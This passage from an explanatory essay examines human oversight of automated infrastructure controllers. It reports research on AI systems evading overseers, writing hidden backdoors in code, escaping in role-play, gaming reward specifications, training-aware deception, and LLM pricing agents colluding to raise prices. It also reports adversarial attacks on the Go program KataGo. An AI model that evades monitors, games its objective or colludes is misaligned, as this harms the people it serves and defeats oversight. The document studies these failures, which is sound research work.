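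Another criticism, made in a review by Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, is that levels of autonomy neglect people's awareness of the situation, changes of context and trust. Manheim and Homewood, who discuss the review, trace this neglect to a simplified version of the strategist John Boyd's model of decision-making, the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop. The scales concentrate on who decides and who acts, but most of the difficulty in Boyd's model is in orienting, or working out what the observations mean. For example, an operator may have full power to override the pumps but not know that a pressure sensor has failed.

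### Is there time to intervene?

None of the scales measures how quickly harm arrives. A person can prevent a particular harm only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

with the clock starting when the fault begins. Action time has to run until the action takes effect, since pressing a button does not refill a tank. The times should also be close to the worst that the utility expects. An average response of ten minutes is little comfort on the night when it takes an hour.

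Take the tank, with figures invented for illustration. At midnight it holds 1,000 cubic metres of water, of which 400 are the reserve for fighting fires. The controller wrongly leaves the pumps off while the town uses 100 cubic metres an hour. The time to harm is

(1,000 − 400) ÷ 100 = 6 hours.

The alarm sounds at 700 cubic metres, three hours after the fault begins. The engineer needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and find the cause. If the remote switch fails, it takes another 50 minutes to drive to the site and start enough pumps to stop the fall. The response is then complete 4 hours 10 minutes after the fault begins, so unattended operation passes the test for this fault with nearly two hours to spare.

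Now suppose a main bursts and drains the tank at 600 cubic metres an hour, so it will reach its reserve level in one hour. The alarm sounds after 30 minutes, and the engineer again needs 70 minutes, this time to close a valve. The valve therefore closes 1 hour 40 minutes after the burst, which is too late. The controller now fails the test, although its level of autonomy and the engineer on call haven't changed.

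Raising the alarm level might seem to solve this. The lowest level that leaves enough time is

reserve + outflow × (decision time + action time).

For the idle pumps, this is about 517 cubic metres. For the burst main it is 1,100, more than the tank held at midnight, so no tank-level alarm could have given the engineer enough warning. The town would need to change another term, for example with a valve that closes automatically or an engineer on site.

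A grid disturbance leaves far less time. A grid keeps its alternating current at a steady frequency, 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe, by matching generation to demand, and the frequency drops if a large power station suddenly disconnects. Suppose, again for illustration, that it falls by 0.25 hertz each second and that relays start cutting off customers at 49 hertz. The operators then have four seconds to respond. If the alarm takes two seconds to appear, the decision ten and the switching three, they need 15 seconds. Better training can't close the gap, because even an operator who decided instantly would need five.

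People can oversee an automatic grid-balancing system only before and after a disturbance. Beforehand, they decide how much spare generation to keep ready and test the automatic response, which could be an ordinary fixed relay. Afterwards, they decide how to restore supply. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend much the same division, with people out of the loop for millisecond balancing and in it for restoration. But they also say that higher autonomy is acceptable only if the system allows a timely transfer of control. A four-second event is too short for a timely transfer to a person, so the balancing system can meet that condition only between events.

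Passing the time test shows that a rescue is possible, but whether the engineer would notice the alarm and choose the right remedy depends on how well people supervise automation.

### The dispute over full autonomy

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) gives 12 arguments against ever making AI fully autonomous, ranging from existential threat to social bias. It uses a three-level scale of autonomy from earlier work on space systems. A level 1 system achieves the objectives people set for it, a level 2 system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a level 3 system develops objectives of its own. The paper defines "fully autonomous" as level 3 without responsible human oversight.

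By that definition, the small pump controller isn't fully autonomous even at night when nobody is watching, because engineers wrote its objective. Adewumi and colleagues say they do not oppose autonomous AI as such. They make an exception for level 2 autonomous weapons without responsible oversight, which they regard as enough for an existential threat even though such weapons would not set their own goals. This exception doesn't fit their scale, because the danger comes from the weapon's authority and the severity of the harm, which their levels don't measure.

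Their position assumes that a learning system may come to pursue goals nobody gave it, and that a responsible person could notice and stop it. The evidence for the first assumption comes largely from frontier language models, including a study by Meinke and colleagues that they cite as showing that models modify their goals. This evidence is more relevant to a language model running the pumps than to a network trained only on pump data. The second assumption fails in a four-second disturbance because a person doesn't have enough time to notice the problem and stop the system.

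Sharma and Pursiainen propose bounded autonomy for infrastructure, in which machines handle routine and very fast tasks within limits while people keep authority over strategic and high-consequence decisions. They reject full automation because crises in connected infrastructure often go beyond anything in a system's training data. They also consider a simple human override insufficient. In their account, the EU AI Act's oversight requirement permits fully automated operation of high-risk systems, though designers must include, where relevant, limits that the system can't override.

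Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, proposes a larger role for software agents, which would coordinate data centres, networks and energy systems in a closed loop, within set policies and physical limits. A digital twin would be used to check each action before the agents carried it out. The check is reliable only if the twin matches the real plant closely. If a twin of a town's water network left out burst mains, a schedule that empties the tank could pass the check.

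Sharma and Pursiainen's plan depends on designers setting the right limits, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that crises exceed what designers foresee. They propose handing unexpected situations to people. This works only if something recognises the unexpected situation early enough and the people perform better than the machine. Sharma and Pursiainen concede that stress and information overload impair human judgement in such situations. They support the plan with reasoning and existing standards, but not with a trial comparing it with the alternatives.

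A few researchers defend full autonomy. Adewumi and colleagues cite a proposal for it by Liu and colleagues, who acknowledged that a fully autonomous system might meet its performance goals while making incorrect decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of their observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it could be justified where human intervention demonstrably makes results worse, or in a closed environment such as a simulation.

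The two camps disagree less about infrastructure than their papers' titles suggest. Both would probably accept an unattended pump controller with a fixed objective, firm limits and a person responsible for it. They would disagree more if a utility let a general model choose the water system's objectives.

### How SAFERai.power uses autonomy levels

The American power industry has begun to write its own scheme. In August 2026, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) launched SAFERai.power to help utilities decide whether an AI system is ready for use. EPRI (2026) plans to produce a risk framework that includes autonomy levels, templates for evidence from suppliers and utilities, and an open-source assessment tool. According to T&D World, the founding members include the grid operators PJM and MISO, the reliability body NERC, large utilities such as Duke Energy, and the technology companies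 Microsoft and NVIDIA.

According to EPRI's *SAFERai.power* page, the scheme distinguishes advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and "exceptional autonomous use". Safeguards will become stronger with the consequences of failure and with the system's access, "write authority" (its power to change things, not just read them) and operational reach. This addresses much of what the older scales omit. A read-only adviser and a breaker controller would need different safeguards even if both ran unattended. The listed factors do not include the time available to intervene, though the completed framework could still include it.

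EPRI also plans to collect evidence about a product separately from evidence about its deployment, because a utility can install a sound product unsafely. For example, a supplier's tests of a pump controller would not show whether the town's on-call engineer lives 15 minutes or an hour from the site.

By early October 2026, EPRI had published the initiative's aims, planned contents and timetable, but apparently no definitions of the four kinds of use or rules for assigning a system to one of them. The timetable puts pilot evaluations in months 7 to 12 and version 1.0 in months 13 to 18. If the count began with the August launch, version 1.0 is due between about August 2027 and January 2028. EPRI's target for the full toolkit is 2028.

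## When supervisors cannot judge what the system does

The first premise of the oversight argument is that once a system surpasses its supervisors, they can no longer tell its good actions from its bad ones. They can still approve or reject what it proposes, but their approval is then little evidence that the proposal is good.

Suppose the pump controller asks an engineer to approve each day's schedule, and 5 per cent of its schedules are bad. A competent engineer approves 95 per cent of the good schedules and 10 per cent of the bad ones. With these invented figures, the share of approved schedules that are bad is

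(0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6 per cent,

so the approval step has cut the risk about ninefold. An engineer who can't tell the schedules apart approves 95 per cent of both kinds, and 5 per cent of the approved schedules are still bad. Approval can even make things slightly worse. If the system has learned to produce whatever its supervisors like, they might approve 99 per cent of the bad schedules, and the bad share of approved schedules would rise to 5.2 per cent.

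### Can a weaker overseer check a stronger system?

Most proposals for scalable oversight give the human supervisor help from other AI systems. In the nested version, a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often this would work as the capability gap between overseer and overseen model widens.

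They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch misbehaviour and a "Houdini" tries to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which

Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(H − G)/400</sup>),

where G and H are the Guard's and Houdini's ratings at that game. Equal ratings give 50 per cent, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. Each model also had a general rating, taken from a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. The researchers then looked at how skill at each game changed with general ability.

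They expected three stages as models become more intelligent. At first a model can't play a game at all, then its play improves steadily, and beyond some point extra intelligence stops helping. They tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 16 is certain to win, because the opponent can only raise it to between 17 and 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning positions. Once the models had found this rule, their ratings levelled off as predicted.

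The four oversight games were harder. The percentages below are for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Guard's success | As models become more capable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players by discussion and voting | 13.5% | Guards improve faster than Houdinis |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the true answer | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters don't |
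| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program that passes its normal tests | 10.0% | Houdinis improve faster than Guards |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks. All four figures are for the best number of intermediate overseers, and they fall further as the gap widens.

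These estimates are also rough, because Engels and colleagues calculated them from trends in single games and did not run the nested process. They prompted the models to misbehave, and a model that had learned to deceive might act differently. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but were no better at hiding a working one. Still, the results support the premise for a capable system that is trying to get past its overseer.

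The small pump controller isn't trying to evade oversight. Pumping, like the counting game, also has a limit on how well anyone can do, because filling a tank has a minimum cost. Once a controller is near that minimum, greater intelligence gives it little further advantage over the engineer who checks its work.

### Judging an action and judging its outcome

A supervisor can judge an action by working out whether it makes sense or by waiting to see its outcome. Ajeya Cotra (2021) notes in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. People can still judge its play by the final score.

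A supervisor's inability to judge actions is therefore tolerable when the outcomes are clear, prompt and harmless enough to learn from. The pump controller's outcomes vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| What the town cares about | When the outcome appears | Why it may be hard to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure | Within minutes | A sensor may be faulty |
| Electricity cost | By the end of the day | Prices and demand also change |
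| Pipe fatigue | After years | Age, soil and frost also break pipes |
| Spread of contamination | Perhaps never | The event may not happen |

Pressure swings whenever a pump starts or stops, and repeated swings weaken the pipes through fatigue. If a main bursts after eight years, the controller will have made about 140,000 decisions, and nobody will be able to tell which of them contributed.

Engineers can avoid the delay by measuring something that predicts the outcome. Suppose laboratory tests show that a pipe survives 200,000 pressure swings of a certain size. The town's old rules caused ten such swings a day, which would wear out the pipe in about 55 years. If the learned controller causes 40 a day, the pipe will last less than 14 years. An engineer could reject the controller's schedule after reading one day's log. The calculation is harder in practice because real pipes experience swings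 of many sizes, but it relies on what people know about pipes independently of the controller.

Contamination leaves no such daily trace. If sewage entered a tank, a schedule that is cheap on ordinary days could spread the dirty water through half the town before anyone noticed. A spotless ten-year record would not reveal this risk if no contamination had occurred in that time.

### Checking a plan that nobody could have devised

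It's often much easier to check a solution than to find one. With four pumps and 48 half-hours, there are 2<sup>192</sup> possible daily schedules, or about 6 × 10<sup>57</sup>. An engineer could never search them all and may not understand why the controller chose a particular one, but can check that one with a simulator in only 48 steps, updating the tank levels and pressures at each step. The engineer can also test how well the system would handle contamination, which the town may never experience, by adding a simulated contaminant at each pipe junction in turn and counting the homes it reaches before an alarm sounds.

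Power grid operators use a similar check. They generally run a grid so that it can lose any single component, such as a line or a generator, without overloading the rest. Engineers call this the N−1 rule. Suppose three identical lines supply a city that uses 150 megawatts, and each can carry 80. Normally each carries 50. If one fails, the other two carry 75 each, so the grid passes the check.

Now a learned controller proposes to switch one line off. The remaining two would carry 75 megawatts each, and every reading in the control room would look normal. But if one of those two failed, the last line would carry all 150 megawatts, so the plan fails the check. The operator can reject it without understanding why the controller proposed it.

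Such a check covers only the failures on its list. A grid with 5,000 components has 5,000 single losses to simulate but about 12.5 million pairs, and one storm can bring down two lines together. The simulator also has to be accurate. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, explain that it is straightforward to keep an action within fixed limits but hard to ensure that the grid ends up in a safe condition, because the grid responds in complicated ways. They warn that errors in the simulator can let unsafe actions through. Researchers can't easily find those errors by experiment because testing a learning controller on a live grid is dangerous, so they have mostly kept real-world trials to low-risk settings such as heating and cooling in buildings.

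Even so, the premise that supervisors cannot judge what the system does is much weaker for pumps and grids than for advanced general AI. To judge a controller, supervisors need a good simulator and a good list of things that might go wrong, but they don't have to be better than the controller at its job. Nobody has a comparable simulator for the consequences of a general system's business strategy or scientific advice.

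### How a poor player beats a superhuman Go program

A system with excellent results can still have serious weaknesses, even in Go, where results should be the easiest to trust because every game has a winner. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, was far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo almost every time, even though that opponent lost to human amateurs.

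KataGo learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained their program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see or change the network's parameters. The adversary learned from the results of its games which moves led KataGo into mistakes.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. When the researchers blocked early passes, that adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. It let KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the ring by filling every empty point next to it. Amateur players easily learn to anticipate this.

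KataGo plays better when it looks further ahead, which researchers measure in "visits", roughly the number of possible positions it examines before each move. More visits helped it against the adversary, but not enough.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

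At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour even on an expensive home computer. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

These results describe KataGo as it was in 2022. In December of that year, its developers set a small share of its practice games to start from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

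Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's original design was the cause of the weakness.

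| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against a newly trained attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Had trained on positions from two recent attacks | Lost 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Usually beat every adversary it had trained against | Lost 42% at 65,536 visits |
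| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original adversary at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Another attack won 81 per cent against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack took few resources, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually succeed. But most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, and people found them about equally easy to handle. The programs had learned to resist particular examples without learning what they had in common.

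The KataGo project announced stronger networks on its website, KataGo Distributed Training, in March and April 2026. There appears to be no published test of whether these networks resist newly trained attacks, so the 2024 figures may not apply to them.

### Why good average results hid the weakness

A program's overall win rate is a weighted average. If ring positions come up in a fraction f of games,

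overall win rate = (1 − f) × win rate without rings + f × win rate with rings.

Suppose a program wins 99 per cent of ordinary games but only 5 per cent of games with rings, and meets a ring once in 10,000 games. Its overall win rate is 98.99 per cent, so nobody would notice the problem. If an adversary produces a ring in every game, the same program wins only 5 per cent of the time. The program's weakness is the same in both cases, but the adversary has changed how often the program encounters it.

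KataGo's practice games had the same blind spot. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network had too little data to learn about them. A copy of KataGo also shares its misunderstanding, so it would be unlikely to build rings deliberately to exploit the mistake. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave no useful warning either. Wang and colleagues found that these typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before the capture.

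The premise assumes that a system surpasses its supervisors, but KataGo surpassed people only on average. In the ring positions, an ordinary player could judge its moves better than it could. But it was hard to know when to trust the human, because after years of watching KataGo beat professionals, someone who disliked one of its moves would reasonably have assumed they had missed the reason for it.

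An attack's win rate doesn't predict how often a pump controller will fail, because the attack is designed to exploit weaknesses, while changes in the weather and the town's water use are not. An intruder who falsified sensor readings might exploit them deliberately, however. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But a controller could have a similar weakness in some rare combination of high demand, a broken pump and a faulty sensor, and good average results would hide it in the same way.

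A utility could use the same method of attack to test its controller, by training a second program in a simulator to search for the conditions under which the controller does worst. An engineer could judge the results without being a better scheduler than the controller, since low pressure is easy to recognise. The test would find only weaknesses that exist in the simulator, but it would cover far more conditions than a list of scenarios written by hand.

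### Cotra's proposal

Cotra wanted researchers to practise overseeing systems that were better than their supervisors before those systems became dangerous. She suggested using language models that could already outperform some people at a particular task. Her example was GPT-3, a 2020 model trained on enough text about illness that it could perhaps give better health advice than strangers on the internet, though it tended to imitate them instead. The challenge was for supervisors with less medical knowledge than the model to get its best advice and to recognize when they had succeeded.

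She called such systems "narrowly superhuman", but most of them are not narrow in the sense that the pump controller is. GPT-3 is a general model that may be better than certain people at one job. A reader of her post similarly commented that one could claim the same advantage for GPT-3 on almost any subject people write about.

Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write down an adequate score. She excluded AlphaGo Zero because winning and losing provide an exact score to train on. She thought most work on self-driving cars would not qualify either, since simple measures such as the distance to other cars were probably enough to teach good driving. The small pump controller would probably fail her test too, unless the town's less measurable wishes matter a great deal (see *When the system pursues the wrong objective*).

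Her main method was "sandwiching". Researchers choose a model whose ability at some task lies between that of two groups of people. They help the less capable group supervise the model, for example by breaking the problem into parts or by having another model explain technical terms. Then they check whether the result matches what the more capable group would have produced. The more capable group may evaluate the result but must not help produce it. In one of her examples, people who know only English or only French try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people could.

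Another reader of the post estimated an 80 per cent chance that a solution that works across many subjects would require major new ideas. This reader argued that people who rely on human feedback tend to get work that looks good to them, whether or not it is good. Business owners have hired lawyers for centuries, and an owner who knows the law still usually ends up with a better contract. Cotra replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem so far and that nobody yet knew how hard it was.

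A more serious doubt is whether success would carry over to general systems that surpass everyone, since no group of experts could then check the results. Cotra expected that methods that had worked while experts were available would have a good chance of still working without them, but she was very unsure what this would look like. She also accepted that her projects were not designed to detect a model that behaves well in training because it knows it is in training. She hoped smaller cases of such deception would appear first, so researchers could study them.

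In Go, KataGo's defences passed every test based on attacks its developers already knew about, then failed against new ones. An oversight method could similarly succeed on every task where experts can check it and fail where they can't. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder to achieve outside Go, where the rules are less clear and more situations are possible.

Sandwiching is already practical for a general model in a narrow job. If the town used a language model to advise its night operators, a senior water engineer could assess a sample of the schedules they had accepted. If the operators, using any explanations the model provided, accepted nearly the same schedules as the engineer would have, their approval would be some evidence that a schedule was sound. If they accepted almost everything, the town would know it needed a better check than their approval.

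## When the system pursues the wrong objective

The second premise of the oversight argument is that a system optimises the objective people specified, which may differ from what they wanted. For example, an engineer who can judge schedules well may still be unable to write down everything that makes one good.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is an early paper on the problem and describes two forms of it. One is side effects, meaning damage to things the objective leaves out. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way. The other is reward hacking, which many researchers now call specification gaming, where a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for each mess it sees could avoid the penalty by disabling its own vision.

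Very simple systems can pursue the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues mention a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps those that score best. Its task was to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

### Low pressure where nobody measures it

The town's network has 40 points where pressure matters, but sensors at only 5 of them. The designers score each daily schedule as

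score = cost + penalty × number of measured points below the minimum pressure,

and train the controller to make the score as low as possible. It finds two schedules:

| | Cost per day | Low points among all 40 | Low points among the 5 measured | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Schedule B | 930 | 3 | 0 | 930 |

Schedule B saves money by letting the pressure drop in three streets at the top of a hill, where delivering water takes the most energy. None of the three has a sensor, so B gets the better score. Even a penalty of a million for low pressure would not change this, because the controller would multiply it by the zero violations recorded in those streets.

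Choosing B requires neither general intelligence nor intent, since a spreadsheet that sorted schedules by score would also put it first. The controller needs no information about the hill, because reducing the pressure at unmeasured points is one way to lower the score.

The town may have had good reason to trust its five sensors. Under the old pumping rules, their readings might have been a reliable guide to the other 35 points, because nobody was choosing schedules to produce good readings. Amodei and colleagues connect this kind of failure to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

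They also say that designers can often correct such mistakes in fairly simple systems without much harm. The residents on the hill would probably complain within days, and an engineer could add a sensor, but other harms could take much longer to notice.

### Harms outside the score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for side effects in a small grid where an agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. The agent's reward depends only on reaching the goal. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. The agent can therefore earn full reward and still do badly on the second score. The town could do the same in its simulator by training on one score and checking the result against a longer list of things it cares about.

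Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can list and penalise every possible disruption, so they consider penalising change in general. Change has to be measured against a baseline, and "do nothing" is a poor one for pumps, since the tanks would run dry. They suggest using a policy that people already know to be safe, which for the town would be its old pumping rules. The controller would then lose points for leaving the network in a very different state from the one those rules would have produced. But some of the savings come from departing from the old rules, so a large penalty would remove those savings too.

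"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers penalising a system's influence over its surroundings, and shows how an obvious measure of influence, counting the choices a system has, goes wrong. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives a system only one choice, whether to press it, so by this measure the button is almost harmless.

A narrow system may be worse than a general one at avoiding side effects. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that an agent can avoid them only if it understands the value of everything around it, including things left out of its reward. The small pump controller has no concept of a hospital, so it cannot work out that low pressure is worse there than in a car park. A language model could work this out without being told, though it might also bring unwanted tendencies from its training. A controller's limited model of the world makes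 it hard for it to plan around its operators, but also prevents it from inferring what they forgot to specify.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Pricing software provides the most detailed evidence that narrow systems can cause harm by pursuing a simple objective. A firm tells the software to maximise profit, but customers and competition authorities want firms to compete. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which algorithms arrive at prices above the competitive level even though nobody designed them to collude.

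Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this in a simulated market with two firms. Each firm sells one product that costs 1 to make, and in every period both firms choose from the same 15 prices at the same moment. The quantity that firm 1 sells is

e<sup>(2 − p₁)/0.25</sup> ÷ (e<sup>(2 − p₁)/0.25</sup> + e<sup>(2 − p₂)/0.25</sup> + 1),

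where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy neither product. A firm that cuts its price therefore wins some of its rival's customers, but not all of them. If each firm simply made the best reply to the other's current price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.93.

Each firm uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Its algorithm keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices the firms could have charged last time, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the algorithm updates one entry:

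new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones, and was 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ, set at 0.95, determines how much future profit counts. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes picks a price at random to learn more, but less often over time. It has no information about customers or the law, and it can communicate with the other firm only through its prices.

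Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the firms captured:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Across the learning settings tested, the average gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. With the main settings, it was 85 per cent for two firms, 64 per cent for three and 56 per cent for four.

To see what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. In one example, both firms start at 1.78, and each earns about 0.32 per period under the demand formula. A firm that cuts its price to 1.58 earns about 0.35. In the next period, its rival drops to about 1.54, the first firm keeps its own price low, and its profit falls to about 0.25. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the firm that cut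 its price ended up worse off.

Economists call this response punishment, and it distinguishes collusion from a failure to find the best price. When the algorithms gave little weight to future profit, or had no memory of past prices, the gain from collusion mostly disappeared. The two tables had in effect learned by trial and error a strategy familiar to human price-fixers.

The results show that a narrow system can have a harmful side effect, but not that it will act against its owner's instructions. The firms got the profits they asked for, at their customers' expense. A town might well want more than it specified, but its pump controller has no competitor to collude with.

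### Would it happen in a real market?

The algorithms typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years at five minutes per period. Calvano and colleagues argue that prices began to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their software in simulation first. They tested how well this training would carry over by pairing each trained algorithm with a new opponent. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, but the algorithms recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

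Their market was also much simpler than a real one. When another firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60 per cent and punishment became milder. They acknowledge that they tested such complications one at a time, and that firms using different kinds of algorithm might find it harder to coordinate.

Other economists question whether the algorithms coordinated. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that two research teams found that too little exploration can produce prices that only look collusive. A third team found that prices can depend on whether an algorithm also learns what it would have earned at prices it did not charge. The forced price cuts are good evidence against the simplest version of this objection, because the algorithms responded in a way that made the cuts unprofitable.

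The result depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. Q-learning was not among them. One of the seven, called UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. Of the 21 markets without UCB, 20 had reached competitive prices after 10 million periods. But many were slow to do so, and sellers can overcharge customers for years while their software is still learning to compete.

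### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an earlier article with the same title. The researchers tracked how often each station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to the weather and to oil prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks.

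Stations that were already doing well might have been more likely to buy the software, which would make it look more profitable than it was. To reduce this bias, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would adopt it. They estimate that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent.

Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with areas where none did. If the software had only helped each station forecast demand, a single adopter should have benefited too. Where all the stations had adopted it, they also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to follow a price rise.

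We would expect this pattern if the software had learned to discourage price cuts, but the pattern doesn't prove that it had. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and could not see how it worked. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms involved. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same product, in which case the supplier might have coordinated their prices.

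### Language models as pricing agents

Language models can raise prices much faster than Q-learning. Lee put four of them in charge of four competing firms for 200 periods. Lee instructed each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The models received recent prices and their own profits, but could not communicate.

Lee tested the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning set to a minimum. When all four firms in the market used the same model, they captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion with Anthropic's Claude, 72 per cent with Google's Gemini, 24 per cent with DeepSeek and none with OpenAI's GPT. The firms' customers did not benefit under GPT, however, because prices drifted above even the monopoly level. Stronger models might behave differently.

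In theory, mixing different agents should make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models agents with different degrees of patience and predicts that the least patient will be tempted to undercut the others. In Lee's experiment, however, mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive.

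How a firm uses a model can matter as much as which model it buys. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high when they chose a new price each period from a full history that included their rival's prices. Models that saw only a summary of their own profits, and periodically assigned probabilities to different prices, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other. Both kinds of agent were pursuing profit, so a regulator who read only their instructions would miss the difference.

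### Christiano and Ngo on easily measured goals

If pricing software can harm customers by pursuing profit, many such systems together might slowly cause people to lose control of the future. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with Amodei and colleagues, made a similar argument. He suggested that people currently steer society by reasoning about the future they want, but that automated reasoning will gradually become more powerful than theirs. Automated reasoning will be easier to apply to goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than to the goals they actually have, such as preventing crime. Organisations that pursue measurable goals will do better and come to control more resources.

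Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that narrow systems could do this. A policing system that wanted to hide the true crime rate would have to suppress surveys and overcome the objections of people who noticed. That would take planning about as general as a person's, so the danger would come from a misaligned general agent. He added that the more general a system is, the easier it should be to train it to follow vague instructions. He also thought competition was too weak to force most institutions to hand power to such systems, and that people would probably stop a technology that was plainly leading to catastrophe.

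Christiano replied that he had never meant to limit his argument to narrow systems. He meant systems that would understand the world in detail, and that people would select by trial and error because they could not see how the systems worked. He agreed that some existing software has little power to steer the future. He compared a social network's news feed to a toaster, which steers the world only towards more toast, although the feed may increase political polarisation.

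The disagreement then shifted to whether people would notice a system pursuing the wrong goal. Ngo distinguished measurements quick and easy enough to use in training from the slower, more laborious ones that people use to judge a system after deployment. A system never trained on the second kind would have had little chance to learn to game them. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two, because developers would keep choosing systems that also did well on the slower measurements. They would then be selecting for systems that looked good to evaluators but might not be good. He put the chance of getting a system to generalise as intended at between 25 and 75 per cent if people really tried.

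Ngo became more sympathetic to the argument once he understood that it concerned capable general systems, though he still thought it didn't adequately account for how goals generalise. He later removed his criticism from another version of his essay because Christiano had not been writing about narrow, non-agentic AI.

This makes the argument a poor fit for the pump controller. A better controller would save more electricity but would not gain more influence over the town. Christiano's point about organisations applies more readily, because a manager whose bonus depends on the electricity bill may prefer schedule B even after learning about the hill.

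### Where the list of measurements ends

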